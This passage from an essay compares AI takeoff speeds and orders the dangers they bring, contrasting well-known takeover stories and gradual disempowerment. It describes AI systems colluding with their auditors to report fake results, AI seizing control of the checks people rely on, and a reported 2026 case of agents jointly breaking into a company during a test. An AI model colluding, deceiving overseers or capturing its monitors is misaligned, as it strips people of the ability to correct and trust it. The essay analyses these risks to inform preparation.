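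Relations between states could worsen in the same years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that authoritarian countries might expand their industry faster than democracies, by reinvesting more of their output or ignoring environmental rules. A much larger economy could also build far more nuclear warheads. AI takeover comes relatively late in this scenario, but by then AI may already run much of the infrastructure it would need for that.

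*Catastrophe through Chaos* describes the danger of a takeoff at an intermediate speed. People still make important decisions, but under great pressure. They can control AI well enough to gain a major strategic advantage from it, but don't know how to control superintelligence reliably. Every AI problem gets worse at once, and an unlucky series of events ends in catastrophe. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* likewise guesses that, if AI turns out badly, the most likely reason is a "hot mess" of many causes. That guess is plausible but hard to test, since almost any disaster has several causes.

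Under comprehensive AI services, misuse and accidents again come early, as Drexler expected. Autonomous weapons might attack by mistake, and better missile defences could weaken nuclear deterrence. If Drexler's safety claims hold, takeover by a single agent comes late or not at all. Over several decades, a greater danger might be an economy in which automated firms trade mostly with one another and people have less and less say. If this scenario unfolded faster, these dangers would arrive closer together.

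The order without a takeoff depends on what holds AI back:

- If AI reaches a plateau, no new dangers open. People still have to deal with misuse of existing systems, including mass surveillance.
- With steady progress, dangers open one by one, as in the first row of the table.
- With slow diffusion, AI may become dangerous quickly while the organisations that need protection are slow to adopt it. A hospital that takes five years to modernise its software faces a long dangerous period, even if economic growth never changes.

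### What different takeover stories assume

Researchers have illustrated AI takeover with stories that span anywhere from a few days to many years. The table compares seven well-known ones: Bostrom's classic story, two by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, three by Christiano and one by Kokotajlo.

| Story | Speed | Why people don't stop it | What AI has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom: one system becomes superintelligent | Fast | They have no time to react | Defeat everyone, starting with almost nothing |
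| Critch: AI-run organisations take over whole industries within months | Fast | The early benefits are huge, and no one controls all the systems | Defend the industries it already runs |
| Christiano: AI pursues targets that only resemble what people want | Slow | AI is profitable, and the harm is hard to see | Nothing, because people hand over control |
| Christiano: AI learns to make its results look good | Slow | Each repair seems to work for a while | Seize control of whatever people use to check it |
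| Critch: automated firms maximise production | Slow | Competition is intense, and firms influence regulators | Use its economic power to resist people |
| Christiano: AI acquires unrelated goals and waits for a crisis | Slow | Competition continues despite visible harm | Take over after a war or disaster |
| Kokotajlo: one project gradually pulls ahead | Slow | States or companies are racing | Defeat people and rival AI systems |

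The fast stories assume extremely capable AI, because it has to win from a weak starting position or within a very short time. In the slow stories, AI can be less capable because it already controls money, factories or drones. But the slow stories, unlike the fast ones, need a reason for people to keep using AI despite years of growing evidence that it is dangerous. In most of them, the reason is strong competition.

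A scenario that requires many separate mistakes is less likely than one that requires a single mistake. But competition could push every decision in the same direction, which might make the whole series of mistakes almost as likely as one. The plausibility of a slow takeover therefore depends largely on how strong that competitive pressure is.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that people can resist the temptation of short-term gain. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even when doing so might have brought a temporary advantage. Climate change suggests the opposite. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to agree on the problem in the 1980s, but emissions continued because many people profit from them and the harm is delayed and shared. AI would be more like nuclear weapons if mistakes immediately and obviously harmed whoever made them,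 and more like carbon emissions if the harm came years later and fell mostly on others.

### Losing influence without a takeover

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human control over the future without any single attack or seizure of power. In Christiano's mildest story of how this could happen, people train AI systems to reach measurable targets, such as fewer reported crimes, higher reported satisfaction or more wealth on paper. The systems get very good at this, but fewer reported crimes can also mean that victims have stopped going to the police. As AI does more of society's work, the future depends more on these targets and less on what people actually want.

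People might hand most decisions to AI without anyone warning about it, because no single year would look decisive. If they handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, AI would make about half of all decisions after seven years and 90% after 22. The threshold model handles this danger badly because the danger has no clear start date.

In a less mild version, a factory's AI colludes with the AI that audits it to report excellent results that never happened. People discover the fraud, add more checks and punish collusion, and the next results look better. But each fix teaches the systems what people can check. Eventually, it becomes easier for them to control the checks than to do what people want.

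AI can also weaken the informal limits on rulers. Rulers need soldiers, tax collectors and clerks to cooperate, but Chan and colleagues point out that automating important state functions could leave rulers needing the support of fewer people. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up* gives a more hopeful view of economic power, arguing that a democratic government would have to respond if AI caused hardship for most voters. This argument fails if voters have already lost their power to replace the government, which is a good reason to protect elections early.

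### Dangers that arrive before help does

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill, whom Barnett listed as a takeoff sceptic in 2020, argues that a good outcome depends on handling many challenges besides misalignment. These include new weapons, seizure of power by people, rights for digital beings, and the division of resources in space. Many people who expect superintelligence think AI can solve such problems if developers avoid misalignment. But some of these challenges arise before superintelligent help is available, and some opportunities to deal with them close early.

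MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think this requires self-improving software. They estimate that a century of technological progress in a decade would take about 10,000 times as much intellectual research effort. They expect AI to supply at least ten billion times as much within ten years of matching human researchers, even if computing power stops growing. Their estimate includes an extra factor of ten for the limits of physical experiments and equipment. That factor may be too small if, as Luuk argues, research has to wait for one slow test after another.

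A fast takeoff would also bring help sooner. In the invented example, suppose AI at level 60 can solve all these problems for people. At ten levels a year, help arrives five years after the first danger appears, and at ten levels a week, it arrives after five weeks. But people would need good reason to trust the help. Even with excellent advice, vaccine factories would take time to build, and it would be hard to reverse a coup or take back resources that somebody had already claimed.

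### Is a slower takeoff safer?

Cotton-Barratt and Ord give three reasons to prefer a slow takeoff. Safety researchers could study systems that resemble the dangerous ones, which might make their work several times more valuable. Concern would spread through society, so the total amount of safety work might grow a hundredfold or more. And several developers would probably remain competitive, so the outcome would depend less on one system behaving well.

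In the threshold example, each danger stays open for a year at any speed, so the times add up to three years in every row. A slow takeoff is therefore safer only if people defend themselves better when they face one danger at a time, or learn something from each that helps with the next. That seems likely. If dealing with all three at once doubled the time each defence took, the fast total would rise to six years.

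The conclusion changes if only more capable AI can provide the defences. If all three dangers stay open until AI reaches level 60, the total is 11 years at the slow speed and 11 weeks at the fast one. So whether a slower takeoff is safer depends on whether defences mainly need time or better AI. Laws, vaccinations and public understanding take time, while finding flaws in software may depend more on AI.

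Small steps have a similar weakness. If each of twenty steps has a 2% chance of causing disaster, the total chance is about 33%, which may be no better than one large leap. If people learned enough from each step to make the next one a fifth less risky, the total would fall to about 9%. But a long series of steps without a disaster can also lead people to stop checking.

There is some historical evidence that people take a single clear threshold seriously. Before the first nuclear test, physicists investigated whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and scientists later studied whether particle collisions at CERN could be dangerous. Neither group found a reason to stop, so we don't know what they would have done if they had. A slow takeoff may have no comparable moment when everyone agrees that somebody has to check for danger.

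More developers can also mean more chances for a mistake. If ten projects each had an independent 3% chance of releasing a catastrophic system, the chance that at least one did so would be 26%. Rival systems might contain the damage, which is one reason Cotton-Barratt and Ord give for having several, but they don't claim to know whether having many powerful actors is good overall.

Years of rapid change could also ruin plans that people make today. For instance, mass unemployment might cause unrest and weaken the institutions that were going to regulate AI. A slow takeoff still seems safer on balance, because so many defences depend on people and physical work, but people could waste the opportunity it gives them to respond.

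Cotton-Barratt and Ord nevertheless think technical safety research should concentrate on fast takeoff, because far fewer people would have time to work on the problem before one. If 100 researchers contribute before a fast takeoff and 10,000 before the end of a slow one, an extra researcher adds 1% to the work in the first case and 0.01% in the second. They think other decisions should aim to make a slow takeoff more likely. These two aims can conflict. AI modelled on the brain might be hard to understand and therefore dangerous in a fast takeoff, but it might be worse at improving itself and so make a fast takeoff less likely.

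### Building AGI early to slow takeoff down

In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that many people at the company thought the safest combination was short timelines and a slow takeoff. Nobody disputes that more time both before and during takeoff would be better. The argument is that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, for two reasons:

- A few Western companies led the field, and they could coordinate more easily than a larger and more international group might later.
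- Chips would accumulate during a delay, and developers could then use them all at once.

The argument also depends on the assumption that time during takeoff is more useful than time before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments tend to act only after they see a problem. Suppose that building AGI six months sooner makes takeoff three months longer. This is a good trade only if a month during takeoff is worth more than two months beforehand.

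Critics reply that a company can bring AGI closer but can't choose how fast takeoff will be, which depends mostly on the technology. The company may give up time before AGI arrives and get a fast takeoff anyway. Governments could also limit the supply of chips, perhaps more easily than software, because chip production relies on a fragile supply chain in a few countries. And a company that profits from moving fast has an incentive to believe the argument.

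The pauses of 2026 give some support to the hope that a few companies can coordinate, but they were short. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled suggests that getting close to AGI early doesn't guarantee a slow approach. Neither is conclusive, because nobody knows how fast takeoff would have been if AI had developed later.

### The order of dangers in 2026

Events in 2026 partly fit the expected order. In June, Anthropic judged that without its safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. In September, OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework.

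This is weak evidence about the speed of takeoff, because cyberattacks come early in nearly every scenario. The two companies also tested different models and set their own thresholds, so the fact that one threshold was crossed and the other wasn't doesn't show how far apart the dangers are.

The year also brought early examples of AI acting outside human control. Chan and colleagues recount that in July, OpenAI agents given separate tasks in a cybersecurity test worked together and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Small failures like this give people a warning, which most slow takeover stories include but the classic fast one doesn't. How much the warning helps depends on whether developers fix the cause or only the particular flaw.

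The incident also bears on a hopeful argument in *It's 2030 and we fucked up*, which appeared shortly before OpenAI discovered what its agents had done. The essay argues that today's models sometimes cheat or break rules to complete a task but don't secretly pursue unrelated goals, so developers can use AI systems to monitor one another without expecting them to conspire. The agents' behaviour may fit that description of today's models, since they were working on a test, but their cooperation makes the conclusion about monitoring less reassuring.

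The essay also argues that misalignment is unlikely to stay constant as AI helps build its successors. If each generation were 10% more misaligned than the last, misalignment would grow about 2.6-fold over ten generations. If each were 10% less misaligned, it would fall to about a third. In a fast takeoff, ten generations might pass before people found out whether misalignment was growing or shrinking. Chan and colleagues add that people who no longer do the research may lose the expertise to notice.

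### Is the intelligence explosion the right thing to argue about?

One objection to the debate is that whether an intelligence explosion is coming makes little practical difference. If AI can reach a level at which progress explodes, halving the pace of development would only delay the explosion, perhaps from 2028 to 2030. Only a complete halt would prevent it, and that seems very unlikely. Once the explosion began, human safety researchers would fall behind almost immediately.

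Even without an intelligence explosion, AI will become superhuman in most fields before long if it keeps its present pace. In about three years, it went from making mistakes in simple addition to solving mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. A hospital or a government might find it hard to tell steady progress at that rate from an explosion.

This is a good reason not to wait for proof of an explosion before preparing. Better security for hospitals and screening of DNA orders would be useful either way. But a two-year delay matters if an important defence takes one year to build. Speed also affects which preparations are possible, because people can respond to dangers as they appear only if the dangers arrive slowly enough.

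Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to prepare measures in advance and put them into effect as evidence appears. Their three priorities are finding out how far companies have automated AI research, developing ways to steer or limit an explosion, and helping society adapt. Their proposals include war games, emergency plans and tools for checking that countries keep to an agreement. They also warn that a power to slow AI research, meant to prevent loss of control, could if badly designed let a government hold back every company except its favourite, which would make it easier for a few people to seize power.
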